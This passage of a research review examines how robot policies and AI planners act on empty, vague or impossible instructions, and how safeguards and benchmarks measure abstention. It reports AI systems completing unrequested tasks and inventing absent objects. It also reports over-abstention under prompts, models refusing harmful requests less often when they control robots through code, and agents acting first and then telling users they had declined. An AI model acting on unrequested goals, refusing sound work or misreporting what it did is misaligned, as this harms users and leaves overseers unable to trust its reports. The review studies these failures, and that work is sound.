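| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, tuned by Jang and colleagues | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% |
| Evo-1, a small VLA | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

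The arm moved in every one of these rollouts. With an empty instruction, five of the six checkpoints completed a task nobody had requested in 30.5% to 94.0% of rollouts. π0.5 usually put the bowl on the plate. Its ordinary success rate with an empty instruction was 9.0%, which could wrongly suggest that the robot hardly did anything.

SmolVLA completed almost nothing, but it did not stay still. With an empty instruction, it touched the stove first in 198 of 200 rollouts. With "do something", it touched nothing in 153 rollouts, but its hand still typically travelled 42 cm in those.

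A robot that acts on "do something" is arguably obeying, since any task would satisfy the request. This hardly affects the conclusion, because each checkpoint behaved much the same when given "xxx" or no words.

The two GR00T checkpoints also received commands they could not carry out, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". They did not keep still in any of the 400 rollouts. The version tuned for the study completed some other task in 61.0% of its rollouts, and NVIDIA's version did so in 73.0%. When the tuned version received instructions about absent objects, such as "turn on the television", it completed a task in 63.5% of rollouts. Both checkpoints nearly always did the right task when they were given a feasible instruction, so in these tests the instruction determined which task the robot did but not whether it started one.

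One of the six "impossible" commands was "throw the bowl at the wall", which a real robot might well be able to do but should refuse. As in ConflictVLA-Bench, the checkpoints had also been trained on the tasks in the test. In an unfamiliar kitchen they would probably complete fewer unrequested tasks. Some might freeze, as SmolVLA did on Cowling's robot, but that wouldn't show they had learned to wait for a valid instruction unless they still acted on valid ones.

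### Four safeguards

Jang and colleagues tried three ways of preventing these starts and used their existing rollouts to work out what a fourth, a simple switch, would have done:

| Safeguard | Arm kept still on empty, vague and nonsense inputs | Change in success on valid tasks | Instructions about absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written rule in the prompt | 0% for all six checkpoints | 0 to −74.5 points | Not tested |
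| A gate that compares first movements | 96–100% for five checkpoints, 66–100% for π0.5 | +1.0 to −8.0 points for five, −22.5 for π0.5 | Not tested |
| Training on hold-still examples | 1–100%, depending on the training run and input | +2.5 to −1.0 points | Never kept still |
| A switch that blocks motion without a command | 100% if empty, 0% otherwise | None | Never kept still |

Jang and colleagues placed the rule "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. It did not keep any checkpoint still, and three of them completed more unrequested tasks than before. SmolVLA's success on valid instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. Hou and colleagues' prompt to check the premises failed in much the same way. Jang and colleagues tried only one wording, but a policy that was never trained on conditional instructions is unlikely to follow a better-phrased one.

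The gate uses the policy's own movements. At the start of a rollout, it computes one action chunk for the given instruction and another for an empty one, using the same image and the same random noise. It then measures the average distance between them over the H steps of the chunk:

d = (1/H) Σ ‖(a_k − a_k⁰) / σ‖

Here a_k is the movement at step k with the instruction, a_k⁰ is the movement without it, and σ puts the different directions of movement on a common scale. If d is no larger than a threshold τ, the instruction has made no real difference and the arm holds still. To set τ, Jang and colleagues gave each policy the same instruction repeatedly with different random noise and chose a value above 95% of the resulting distances. For their own GR00T checkpoint, τ was 1.179. The median distance was 0.175 for "xxx" and 2.670 for valid instructions, so the gate separated them easily.

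The gate failed for π0.5, letting through 34.0% of the "xxx" rollouts and blocking 22.0% of valid instructions. The blocked instructions came mainly from three tasks, including the one π0.5 most often does unprompted. The idea itself is flawed, because when a user asks for what the arm would have done anyway, the two chunks match and the gate blocks a valid instruction. A request for an absent banana would probably pass if the word "banana" sent the arm somewhere unusual. The gate also works only at the start. By step 75, when most rollouts had already involved contact, about 95% of the chunks for different valid instructions were within τ of each other, so a later check would have stopped the robot in the middle of valid tasks.

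The training method replaced 15% of the instructions in GR00T's fine-tuning data with empty, neutral or random text and changed the correct movement for those examples to holding still. In 1,800 rollouts with an empty instruction, "do something" or "xxx", the resulting checkpoints never completed a task and almost never touched anything. But small movements added up, and in many rollouts the hand drifted more than 5 cm. Three training runs differed only in their random seed. Depending on the input, one kept still in 87.5–100% of rollouts, another in 1–57% and the third in 25–81%. These ranges exaggerate the difference between the runs, because the typical drift was about 3 cm in the best run and 4 to 8 cm in the others, so many rollouts fell just above or below the 5 cm limit.

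The failure was more serious when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene. All three retrained checkpoints started moving every time and completed an unrequested task in 66–70% of rollouts, about as often as without the extra training. They had learned to hold still for text that doesn't look like a command, but recognizing that "Turn on the television" can't be carried out requires checking the scene for a television.

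The simplest safeguard is a switch that blocks all motion until a command arrives, and it works if an operator types or confirms every command. It would have prevented all 188 tasks that π0.5 completed with an empty instruction, but not the 180 that π0.5 completed with "do something" or the 173 with "xxx". If a planner sends commands to the policy, the switch lets them all through, including those based on a false premise.

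### Acting on an explicit intent

Jang and colleagues draw from this the broader principle that a robot should act only on a person's instruction or on an intent it explicitly represents. The representation should cover what the robot is about to do and whether to start now, and its movement should follow from that decision. They present this principle as a requirement they adopt, not a result of their experiments.

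The main argument for an explicit decision about whether to act is that none of the four safeguards checks whether someone has asked for a task that the robot can do in this scene. Engineers can also inspect the decision before the arm moves and trace an accident back to it afterwards. *VITA-E* (2025) describes a simple version, in which a vision-language model outputs a marker for "act" or "halt" along with its spoken reply. Its training examples for halting were made by inserting requests such as "Stop!" at random points in recorded tasks.

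However, an explicit intent can still be wrong: a planner can decide, in plain words, to fetch a mug that doesn't exist. A representation may also have little effect on the arm, as when OpenVLA's activations registered the word "not" and the robot did the forbidden task anyway. The most important requirement is therefore that the arm cannot move without an explicit decision to act. Jang and colleagues want the model that moves the arm to make this decision itself, but their results give no reason to prefer this to a separate planner. Ask-to-Clarify, for example, uses a separate planner, and the motor model doesn't run until the planner signals it to act.

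### Help that nobody asked for

A rule against moving without an instruction would prevent a lot of useful help. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) argues that a robot fully relieves users of delegating only when it helps without being given a goal. In one case from *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026), a test of robots that interact with people, the robot should warn the caregiver at once when someone is at risk of falling. The principle of explicit intent allows both if the robot first decides that help is appropriate.

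Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes*, built a tabletop robot that works this way. When a person finishes moving something, a vision-language model compares images from before and after, then chooses to pick something up, place it or wait. If someone puts a peeler on the table, for instance, the robot should move the potato to the cutting board. They compared this with versions that also received a request, and counted how often each responded appropriately:

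| What the model received | 120 events where help was needed | 60 events where only waiting was right |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 95.0% | 76.7% |
| Images and a broad request, such as "Help the human organize the items" | 90.8% | 60.0% |
| Images and a specific request | 95.8% | 50.0% |

The right-hand column covers cases where no available object fitted the situation. For example, the person might have put down a scoop that suited none of the ingredients, or no number block might have completed the sum. In these cases, a request made the model more likely to move something anyway. So an instruction isn't always a better reason to act than the robot's own explicit judgement, and it can even make that judgement worse.

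The robot still acted wrongly in nearly a quarter of these cases without a request. This may be partly due to its design. Once the model's reasoning names the same object three times in a row, the system fixes that object as the target, and the robot can no longer wait.

A policy can also learn to help without any explicit decision. In *Learning to Assist* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 learned from 100 demonstrations per task when to hand a person tools and parts. The demonstrations included waiting, but the robot sometimes offered a tool too early because of the way it was trained on action chunks. Each chunk covered 16 movements recorded at ten per second, so during the last 1.6 seconds of a wait, the images showed a person who wasn't ready while the chunk already contained the start of the handover. The policy therefore learned to move sometimes when it saw such images.

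While a person sat idle for five minutes, the robot made an average of seven premature handovers and its hand drifted 0.99 m. Xu and colleagues then had the policy generate 16 candidate chunks at a time, favoured those that ended near a known waiting position, and pulled the hand back towards it. This eliminated the premature handovers and cut the drift to 0.06 m, although each figure comes from only two trials. It also slowed the robot's reaction to a person who was ready, from 0.29 to 0.40 seconds. The fix uses no explicit intent, so the principle isn't the only way to prevent false starts. But the fix depends on waiting positions taken from the demonstrations, which a general-purpose robot won't have for a new task.

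Users may want to keep control even when proactive help works well. *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people collaborated best with a robot that helped whenever it could, but most preferred to decide when it should help.

In intermediate cases, the user has begun to speak but hasn't finished. *Premover* (Park, Jeong and Gong, 2026) lets a robot start as soon as a small learned module estimates that the words so far are enough. This shortened tasks on a real arm from 60.5 to 49.7 seconds without lowering the success rate. Starting early would be a bad idea for pouring, but it is reasonable while the arm is only reaching towards the mug, since the arm can still turn back if the sentence ends with "no, leave it".

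### When stopping is unsafe

Keeping still is a sensible default for a robot that hasn't started, but stopping can do harm once it is holding something. For example, the hold action in Jang and colleagues' gate opens the gripper, which is harmless when the gripper is empty but would make a robot carrying a hot pan drop it.

In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied policies trained not to do a particular task. Some never turned on the stove when they controlled the robot from the start, but turned it on every time when they took over from an ordinary policy halfway through. Others left a forbidden task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding, which a test of completion alone would count as a success.

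Their remedy takes recordings of the forbidden task and replaces the correct response at every moment with one that keeps the arm still and the gripper's command unchanged. The policy trains on these together with ordinary recordings of other tasks. After a takeover, it completed the forbidden task in 1.3% of rollouts, compared with 99.7% for the original policy, and the researchers recorded no drops or falls. In the two groups of tasks where they tested each part of the training separately, the policy still succeeded at 93.1% and 96.9% of permitted tasks. But each forbidden task needs its own training, so the method doesn't teach a robot to recognize a faulty instruction. The researchers used it only for tasks where a preset hold had already proved safe.

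For some robots, even switching off is dangerous. A humanoid that loses power falls over, so an emergency stop has to run a program that brings it to a stable position. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define how safely a robot can stop from its present state x as

V(x) = P(it reaches a stable stance in time, without a fall or a forbidden collision | x)

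They train a monitor in simulation to estimate V and trigger the stop when the estimate falls below a chosen level, while stopping is still likely to work. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) similarly specifies balanced standing as the safe state and does not allow the robot to move again until a person resets it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that stopping a remotely driven vehicle may not make the risk acceptable.

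The right way to stop also depends on what the robot is carrying. Sun and colleagues' humanoid ends up standing with both arms raised, which would be dangerous if it were holding a pan of hot oil. Holding the pan still is better, but only until the robot's grip fails or someone walks into it. The robot should put the pan down on a free burner, even if nobody has told it to. This fits the principle of explicit intent if the robot decides to make the pan safe and moves only as far as that requires. Better still, the robot should find out that it can't complete the instruction before it picks up the pan.

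## Declining too rarely and too often

A robot that can speak abstains when it asks a question, reports a problem or refuses instead of carrying out an instruction. It can get this decision wrong in two ways:

| | The robot acts | The robot abstains |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction is sound | Correct | Over-abstention: "Are you sure you want the mug in the dishwasher?" |
| The instruction is faulty | Error: with no mug in sight, it loads a bowl | Correct: "There is no mug here." |

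A robot that abstains needlessly inconveniences the user more by refusing than by asking a question. The user can answer a question with one word, but has to do the job themselves after a refusal. In Derner's table, a needless refusal also carries a higher penalty than a needless question.

### Grounds for declining

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts a command. Each can fail for the mug and the dishwasher:

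| Condition | What the robot has to establish | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | It knows how to do the task | It has never opened this kind of dishwasher |
| Capacity | It is physically able to do it | The mug does not fit, or there is no mug |
| Priority and timing | It can do it now | It is carrying a hot pan |
| Social role | It has to obey this speaker | The voice came from the television |
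| Permissibility | Doing it breaks no rule | The mug is a colleague's antique, and the dishwasher would ruin it |

Their program checks that the sentence is a command, then looks for a plan that would carry it out. If it finds one, it applies a rule that covers the last two conditions:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts the result a speaker wants as a goal if it has an obligation to bring that result about and no permission to leave it undone. It has that permission if there is a risk of harm to anyone, including itself. Finally, the program starts the task and monitors it for failure.

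In a demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot at the edge of a surface to walk forward. Its sonar detected nothing ahead to stand on, so it replied, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." The program stored this fact, and when the person repeated the command, the robot rejected it before trying, saying, "But, it is unsafe." The person then promised to catch the robot. It accepted this as an exception to its safety rule and walked forward when told again.

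The robot gave its reason, so the person could supply the missing fact. Similarly, a user who hears that the mug is too tall can suggest removing the upper rack. But the robot trusted the person's promise without checking it, which would be a poor policy if the person were lying or standing too far away.

Briggs, Williams and colleagues argue in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* that refusing for lack of ability should be uncontroversial, and that robots need the other grounds for refusal too. In one of their examples, a contractor asks for another plank for the floor, and the robot tears one off the neighbour's fence. The robot knew how to do this and was strong enough, and the contractor was entitled to give it orders, but that authority didn't extend to the neighbour's property.

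The five conditions don't cover every faulty instruction. They apply only once the robot has understood what the speaker wants, so they don't help it choose between two mugs on the counter. They also don't cover the dishwasher full of clean dishes, where the robot can obey without breaking a rule.

How a robot should respond when it doesn't carry out a command depends on the reason. If it doesn't know which mug the user means, it can ask. If the command is unacceptable, asking a question can do harm, because "Which window should I break?" implies that breaking one would be fine. Briggs and colleagues cite early evidence that such questions can badly influence both the speaker and bystanders, and they recommend that the robot clearly reject the command.

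### Six planners and 6,069 faulty instructions

RoboAbstention, the benchmark that Yeke and colleagues published in May 2026, measures how often planners abstain from faulty instructions. It uses 1,250 photographs, 250 from each of five robotics datasets, and a program generates the instructions in three steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lists the objects in each photograph with their colours, sizes, states and locations. It also names some ordinary objects that are absent.
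2. Fixed rules search the list for possible faults. Two red bowls make "the red bowl" ambiguous, and a monitor that is already off makes "Turn off the monitor" pointless.
3. The program inserts these objects into 171 sentence templates and keeps at most one instruction per category for each photograph.

The planner receives a photograph and an instruction and describes what it would do. GPT-5.4 Mini then labels the answer "act" or "abstain". To check these labels, four people labeled 200 answers and settled their disagreements by discussion. GPT-5.4 Mini's labels matched theirs on 97.5% of the answers.

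Yeke and colleagues tested six main models. These are the shares of instructions from which they abstained, with the pooled rates calculated from the published counts:

| Category | Example | Instructions | All six models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | "Give me the rubber duck" | 1,250 | 41.3% | 75.2% | 31.7% |
| Personal taste | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 242 | 25.0% | 31.8% | 60.3% |
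| Contradiction | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | 837 | 23.7% | 36.3% | 16.6% |
| Missing ability | "Does the orange smell bad?" | 1,067 | 17.9% | 44.8% | 19.6% |
| Underspecified | "Move that over there" | 1,246 | 12.0% | 20.5% | 2.6% |
| Goal already achieved | "Turn off the monitor" | 957 | 11.6% | 28.5% | 7.0% |
| Physically impossible | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | 50 | 9.3% | 26.0% | 6.0% |
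| Ambiguous reference | "Move the wooden block to the edge of the table" | 420 | 2.6% | 6.0% | 1.9% |
| All | | 6,069 | 20.5% | 39.0% | 16.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overall rate and Qwen 3.5 27B the lowest, at 9.2%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, the only one of the six models built for robots, came fourth. It usually recognized that it couldn't know the user's favourite drink, but it almost never asked what "that" and "there" meant.

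Some of these low rates are less bad than they look. The standard prompt instructed the planner to be "action-oriented" and describe what it would do to complete the task, but didn't mention that it could decline. The rules also count two matching red bowls as ambiguous even if the user would be happy with either. But this doesn't excuse the results for the rubber duck, where the six models still proceeded in most cases.

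Yeke and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's descriptions can also be wrong. If Claude misses an object or misreads its state, the benchmark may penalize a planner for accepting a sound instruction.

### What the planners did instead

To find out why planners fail to abstain, Yeke and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini describe each of GPT-5.4's failures and group similar ones. In the largest group, with 964 answers, the planner arbitrarily picked one of several possible targets. In another 702 answers, it treated an uncertain identification as definite. In 430, it invented an object, for example by describing how it would pick up a red card that wasn't there.

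Smaller groups contain some more inventive answers:

- To find out whether an object was soft, the planner proposed squeezing it, although the robot had no sense of touch.
- Asked for the "ugliest" mug, it chose one as if ugliness were a visible property like colour.
- It resolved a conflict between two destinations by putting the object on the "table area of the tray".
- When it couldn't identify a real apple, it handed over a toy one.

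The groups overlap, and a language model both wrote the descriptions and sorted them, so the counts are only a rough guide. Some supposed failures are debatable. When told not to touch a cup, the planner proposed pushing it with a cloth, which might be what the user wanted. Another group consists of plans to search for an unseen object, which may also be sensible.

More reasoning didn't make the planner more cautious. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained from 14.2% of the instructions without reasoning, 14.8% with low effort, 11.6% with medium and 9.8% with high. Nearly all of the net drop from no reasoning to high effort came from two categories. The rate fell from 12.7% to 4.6% for missing objects and from 17.7% to 5.1% for underspecified instructions. Yeke and colleagues suggest that a model with more time to think devises workarounds instead of recognizing that it should stop. This is plausible, but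 they varied reasoning effort in only one model. Model size made little difference within the same family.

### What a better prompt changes

Yeke and colleagues then tried three other prompts on 1,000 of the instructions. One added an explicit policy on when to abstain, one added worked examples, and one combined both:

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.2% | 15.4% |
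| Abstention policy | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Worked examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

So these planners can abstain when the prompt encourages it, unlike the policies that Hou and colleagues told to check an instruction's premises. But the new prompts also revealed much of what the benchmark tests. Their written policy lists the benchmark's categories almost one by one, and their examples include one from each. A household robot will also meet faults that are not on that list.

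A more basic problem is that RoboAbstention doesn't test planners on any instructions they should carry out. The only such instruction in its materials is a worked example in the prompts. A planner that declined everything would score 100%, so a rise from 18% to 94% could reflect better judgement, a general reluctance to act, or both.

Suppose one in ten instructions given to a home robot is faulty, and its planner abstains from 94% of the faulty ones and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 instructions, it would correctly decline about 9 and needlessly decline 27, so about three-quarters of its questions and refusals would be a nuisance. RoboAbstention would still give it the same score as a planner that declined as many faulty instructions but no sound ones.

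### Testing both errors together

*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents AbstainEQA, a test that can detect over-abstention. It uses questions about a home rather than commands. The researchers first had 50 people write 500 questions for a robot and found that 32.4% lacked information the robot would need. They then combined 1,636 answerable questions from an existing benchmark with 1,636 that annotators had written to be unanswerable, such as "What material is the teddy bear on the bed?" when there is no teddy bear on the bed.

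People declined 91.2% of the unanswerable questions, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined 42.8%. As in RoboAbstention, questions with ambiguous references were especially hard for models. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 4.4% of these, compared with 88.6% for people.

The answerable questions show what happens when a prompt encourages abstention. Wu and colleagues report each model's precision and recall in declining unanswerable questions. Because the test has equal numbers of both kinds of question, these figures also give the share of answerable questions that the model declined:

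| System and prompt | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, standard | 28.6% | 8.6% | 20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, general advice on abstaining | 75.9% | 57.6% | 18.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, detailed advice | 61.9% | 41.2% | 20.7 points |
| HM-EQA, standard | 27.2% | 20.7% | 6.5 points |
| HM-EQA, general advice | 81.5% | 64.7% | 16.8 points |
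| HM-EQA, detailed advice | 99.5% | 100% | −0.5 points |

The prompts raised the rates at which Qwen declined answerable and unanswerable questions by similar amounts, so it became more reluctant to answer without getting better at telling the two apart. HM-EQA, a system that explores a home before answering, improved somewhat with general advice. With detailed advice, it declined almost every question, which would have looked nearly perfect if the test had included only unanswerable ones.

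The planners in RoboAbstention were stronger than these models, so they may well have lost less of their ability to tell sound instructions from flawed ones under the new prompts. Researchers would have to run the same prompts on sound instructions for the same photographs to find out.

Including sound cases isn't enough if the wording reveals the answer. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on their questions, the share it classified correctly rose from 59.6% to 86.5%. But a version trained without images also reached 86.5%, and a simple program that counts words reached 85.9%. Words such as "who" and "design" were more common in the unanswerable questions, so the models could ignore the scene. The GR00T checkpoints had a similar fault after Jang and colleagues trained them to hold still. The checkpoints stopped for nonsense text but not for a request to turn on a television that wasn't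 there.

A fairer test would use the same sentence in two scenes. Given "Put the mug in the dishwasher", the robot should act when the mug is on the counter and reply when someone has taken it away. A planner that relies only on the wording will get one of the two wrong. The test should also count questions and refusals separately, because a needless refusal is worse than a needless question.

Research on software agents has taken pairing further. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks, each with a sound version and a faulty one that differ in one detail of the instruction, the environment or the available tools. An agent gets credit only if it acts on the sound version and abstains from the faulty one, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero. Choosing between the two at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1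 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly and 59.1% of the faulty ones.

Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, tested more directly whether a prompt can improve the decision to ask. They gave data-science agents clear and ambiguous versions of the same tasks, with prompts that either encouraged or discouraged questions. When encouraged, agents also asked about clear tasks, often about matters of style. When discouraged, many guessed silently on ambiguous ones. One exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro with the discouraging prompt, which asked about 94% of the tasks that were ambiguous about what to predict and none of the clear ones. But no combination of model and prompt worked well on both this kind of ambiguity and the other kind tested, which concerned how the result would be scored. Developers therefore can't assume that a prompt that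 works for one kind of fault will work for others.

### Words and actions

A tester has to record both what the robot tells the user and what it does, because the robot may already have acted by the time it replies. In 2.6% of the faulty tasks in AgentAbstain, the agent took the critical action and then told the user that it had declined. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A household robot might similarly put a dirty mug among the clean dishes and then say that the dishwasher shouldn't be opened. In another 17.8% of the faulty tasks, the agent stopped without explaining why, which does no damage but leaves the user waiting.

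Evidence of a fault doesn't always stop an agent either. Some faults in AgentAbstain emerged only during the task, and in 74% of the failures on these, the agent went ahead even though it had already received the information that revealed the problem.

How a model controls the robot may also affect whether it declines. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes simulated tests in which seven leading models received harmful instructions. They refused 73% of requests made in text, but only 25% when they had to write a program for the robot and 18–19% when they set the position of its hand or joints directly. Harmful instructions differ from faulty ones, so these rates don't apply to requests for a missing mug. But they are a good reason to distrust tests, such as RoboAbstention, that use only written plans.

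### Google's published policies

Google's documents for its robot models mention the problem but include little about how often the models decline correctly. The *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card*, for a VLA from 2025, lists "misalignment with user instruction" among the safety risks its developers considered. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, the model card for the planner in RoboAbstention, prohibits safety-critical uses such as healthcare and transport, which leaves users to keep the planner out of settings where wrongly deciding to act could be most dangerous.

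Google launched the planner's successor on 30 July 2026, so the 16.5% in RoboAbstention describes an older model. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, call the new planner Google's safest and report that it stops a humanoid when a person comes near, then resumes once the area is clear. They also announce a benchmark, presumably ASIMOV-Agentic, but give no results for judging feasibility or asking for clarification. A high score for asking would be reassuring only if the robot also rarely asked about tasks it could have done without asking.

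## Looking before deciding that an instruction cannot be followed

A robot that sees no mug can't yet conclude that there isn't one. The mug may be behind the kettle, in a cupboard or just outside the camera's view. Similarly, a robot told to put a doll in a cup may find something already in the cup but be able to take it out. Before declining an instruction, a robot should check whether the object is absent or only out of sight, and whether it can remove the obstacle itself.

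### What one image leaves open

A camera image shows only the surfaces that face the camera. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) points out that the robot may need a new viewpoint to see a target behind an obstacle, and a narrower field of view to make out a distant one. No viewpoint reveals the inside of a closed drawer, so the robot has to act to see inside, as *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes.

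The instruction is also evidence about the scene, because people usually know roughly where their things are. *VLN-NF* cites a memory study in which people got an object's location wrong in about one of seven attempts to recall it. Suppose that users who mention a mug in the kitchen are wrong equally often. Before the robot looks, the odds are 6 to 1 that the mug is there. If a search has probability q of finding a mug that is there, the odds after an unsuccessful search are 6(1 − q) to 1.

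| Chance that the search would have revealed the mug | Chance that the mug is there anyway |
|---|---|
| 50%, such as one glance | 75% |
| 90% | 38% |
| 95% | 23% |
| 99% | 6% |

If the robot doesn't see the mug after one glance, it has most likely overlooked it. To decide when to stop searching, the robot needs a realistic estimate of the chance that its search so far would have found the mug if it were there. That chance depends on how much of the kitchen the robot has covered and how reliably it recognizes mugs.

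An image can be equally uninformative about obstacles. If a drawer won't open, it may be jammed, or a latch that the robot hasn't noticed may be holding it. *Open-World Law-to-Action* (2026) proves that pulling again can't distinguish these cases as long as the robot never moves the latch:

P(latch | attempts) / P(jammed | attempts) = P(latch) / P(jammed)

Every attempt fails whether or not there is a latch, so the failures don't favour either explanation. Looking for a latch is worthwhile when P(latch) > c / (ρs), where c is the value lost by looking, as a share of the value of finishing the task, ρ is the chance that looking reveals a latch if there is one, and s is the chance that the robot then succeeds. With c = 0.1, ρ = 0.8 and s = 0.5, the robot should look if it thinks the chance of a latch is above 25%.

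### Whether searching counts as a failure

Researchers disagree about what a robot should do when it can't see the object named in its instruction. In RoboAbstention, Yeke and colleagues counted a proposal to search as a failure to abstain. In 287 of its failed answers, GPT-5.4 proposed a search, assumed it would succeed and carried on with the task. VLN-NF does nearly the opposite by taking credit away from a robot that gives up before it has searched the room.

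The robot in VLN-NF moves between fixed viewpoints in scans of real buildings. It must reach the room named in its instruction, search it for an object and answer FOUND or NOT-FOUND. The instructions come in pairs with the same starting point and room. One names an object that is in the room, such as the exhaust fan in the laundry room. In the other, a language model has replaced that object with a plausible one that is not in the room, such as a stool. An object detector checks every view of the room for the new object, and a manual audit of 5% of the pairs found errors in fewer than 2%. The dataset has 2,362 pairs for training, 234 for testing in familiar buildings and 718 for testing in new ones.

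The main score for an attempt is

S_room · S_answer · C · ℓ / max(p, ℓ) · min(1, p / ℓ)

S_room is 1 if the robot reached the room, and S_answer is 1 if it answered correctly; each is otherwise 0. C is the share of the room's objects that the robot saw, p is the distance it travelled in the room, and ℓ is the length of a reference search. A robot that answers correctly after seeing 80% of the objects scores 0.4 whether it travelled half or twice the reference distance.

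These are the results in new buildings. The third column is the second divided by the first.

| System | Reached the room | Reached it and answered correctly | Correct once in the room | Objects seen | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET, trained on example routes | 53.8% | 33.8% | 63% | 69.5% | 4.2% |
| NavGPT | 8.2% | 5.4% | 66% | 59.1% | 1.0% |
| MapGPT | 30.0% | 14.0% | 47% | 63.3% | 3.2% |
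| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with numbered viewpoints | 39.4% | 22.0% | 56% | 80.9% | 1.5% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 82.1% | 6.1% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 66% | 82.8% | 5.6% |

DUET originally had no way to report a missing object. *VLN-NF* reports that adding NOT-FOUND as a possible answer and training DUET on reference searches led it to give up too early. Many different routes are good searches, and the training examples don't mark when a search is complete. *VLN-NF* proposes another system, ROAM, which uses a trained navigator to reach the room and then a language model to direct the search. The language model is told to continue until it has found the object or run out of viewpoints. The evidence that DUET gave up too early is indirect, mainly that it saw less of the room than ROAM did.

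ROAM's advantage comes mostly from reaching the room more often. When it did reach the room, it was right in only 64% to 66% of cases. A robot that always answered NOT-FOUND would be right about half the time, because half the instructions name a missing object. When ROAM wrongly reported an object missing, 55.7% of the time it had failed to reach the room, and 31.0% of the time it had failed to recognize what it saw. The language models in this test are old, and newer ones would probably be more accurate.

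The main score's formula also makes no exception for objects that are present, so a robot that spots the exhaust fan from the doorway and stops there loses points for not exploring the laundry room. This penalty makes sense when the robot has to show that an object is absent, but not when it only has to find one.

Whether each test's answers are correct depends on what the robot can do. RoboAbstention's answers are correct if the photograph shows everywhere the object could be, or if the robot can't move its camera. But each photograph is a single frame, so a duck that isn't in it may be just outside. VLN-NF's answers are correct if the robot is allowed to walk around and the user has named a room, which limits the search. The robot in VLN-NF can't open anything, so a stool in a closed closet counts as absent.

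The tests are compatible on the most important point: a robot must not plan as if it had already found the object. "I don't see a duck, so I'll check the drawer" is a good answer, but a plan that ends with handing over the duck is not. RoboAbstention's two labels, "act" and "abstain", can't separate these two responses. When a robot gives up, it should report where it looked, so that a user who hears "There's no mug on the counter or in the cupboards" can suggest the dishwasher.

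### Pigey and the hidden doll

Pigey, the system in *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*, searches by acting. Its planner is a general vision-language model that controls two existing skills, neither of which received further training. It works in a loop:

1. *Observe.* The planner receives an image from the camera on the robot's wrist and a list of the objects that a detector has found.
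2. *Act.* It sends one short command either to TiPToP, a program that plans grasps and placements of rigid objects, or to π0.5, which handles cables, cloth and things inside containers.
3. *Check.* A sensor measures whether the gripper is holding anything, and the planner examines a new image. If the gripper is empty, the step counts as a failure even if the skill reported success.
4. *Retry.* After a failed grasp, the planner looks again and tries once more, then switches to the other skill.

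The planner can declare the task done only after a fresh look at the scene.

In one task, the instruction was "Pick up the doll and put it in the basket", and the doll was under a box. The planner found no doll on its list, lifted the box, looked again and put the doll in the basket. In the occupied-cup task, it took a computer mouse out of the cup before putting the doll in.

Each system made five attempts at each of 30 tasks on a real robot arm, with Claude Opus 4.7 as Pigey's planner:

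| Kind of task | Tasks | π0.5 alone | TiPToP alone | Pigey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pick-and-place | 4 | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| World knowledge | 4 | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Choosing by a condition, such as "smallest" | 4 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Several steps | 4 | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Spatial relations | 4 | 20% | 75% | 100% |
| Obstacles and safety | 4 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Recovery from disturbances | 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
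| Memory | 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All | 30 | 16.7% | 48.7% | 97.3% |

Most of this improvement has little to do with faulty instructions. For example, "Pick up something you would put in ratatouille" is a sound request that π0.5 can't interpret. The hidden doll and the occupied cup are the most relevant tasks, and there Pigey succeeded in all ten attempts while the other systems failed every time. However, Pigey's prompt already told it how to find the doll. If nothing on the list matched the target, it was to move aside the object most likely to be covering it and look again. The doll result therefore shows that a planner can carry out this strategy, but not that it would have thought of it.

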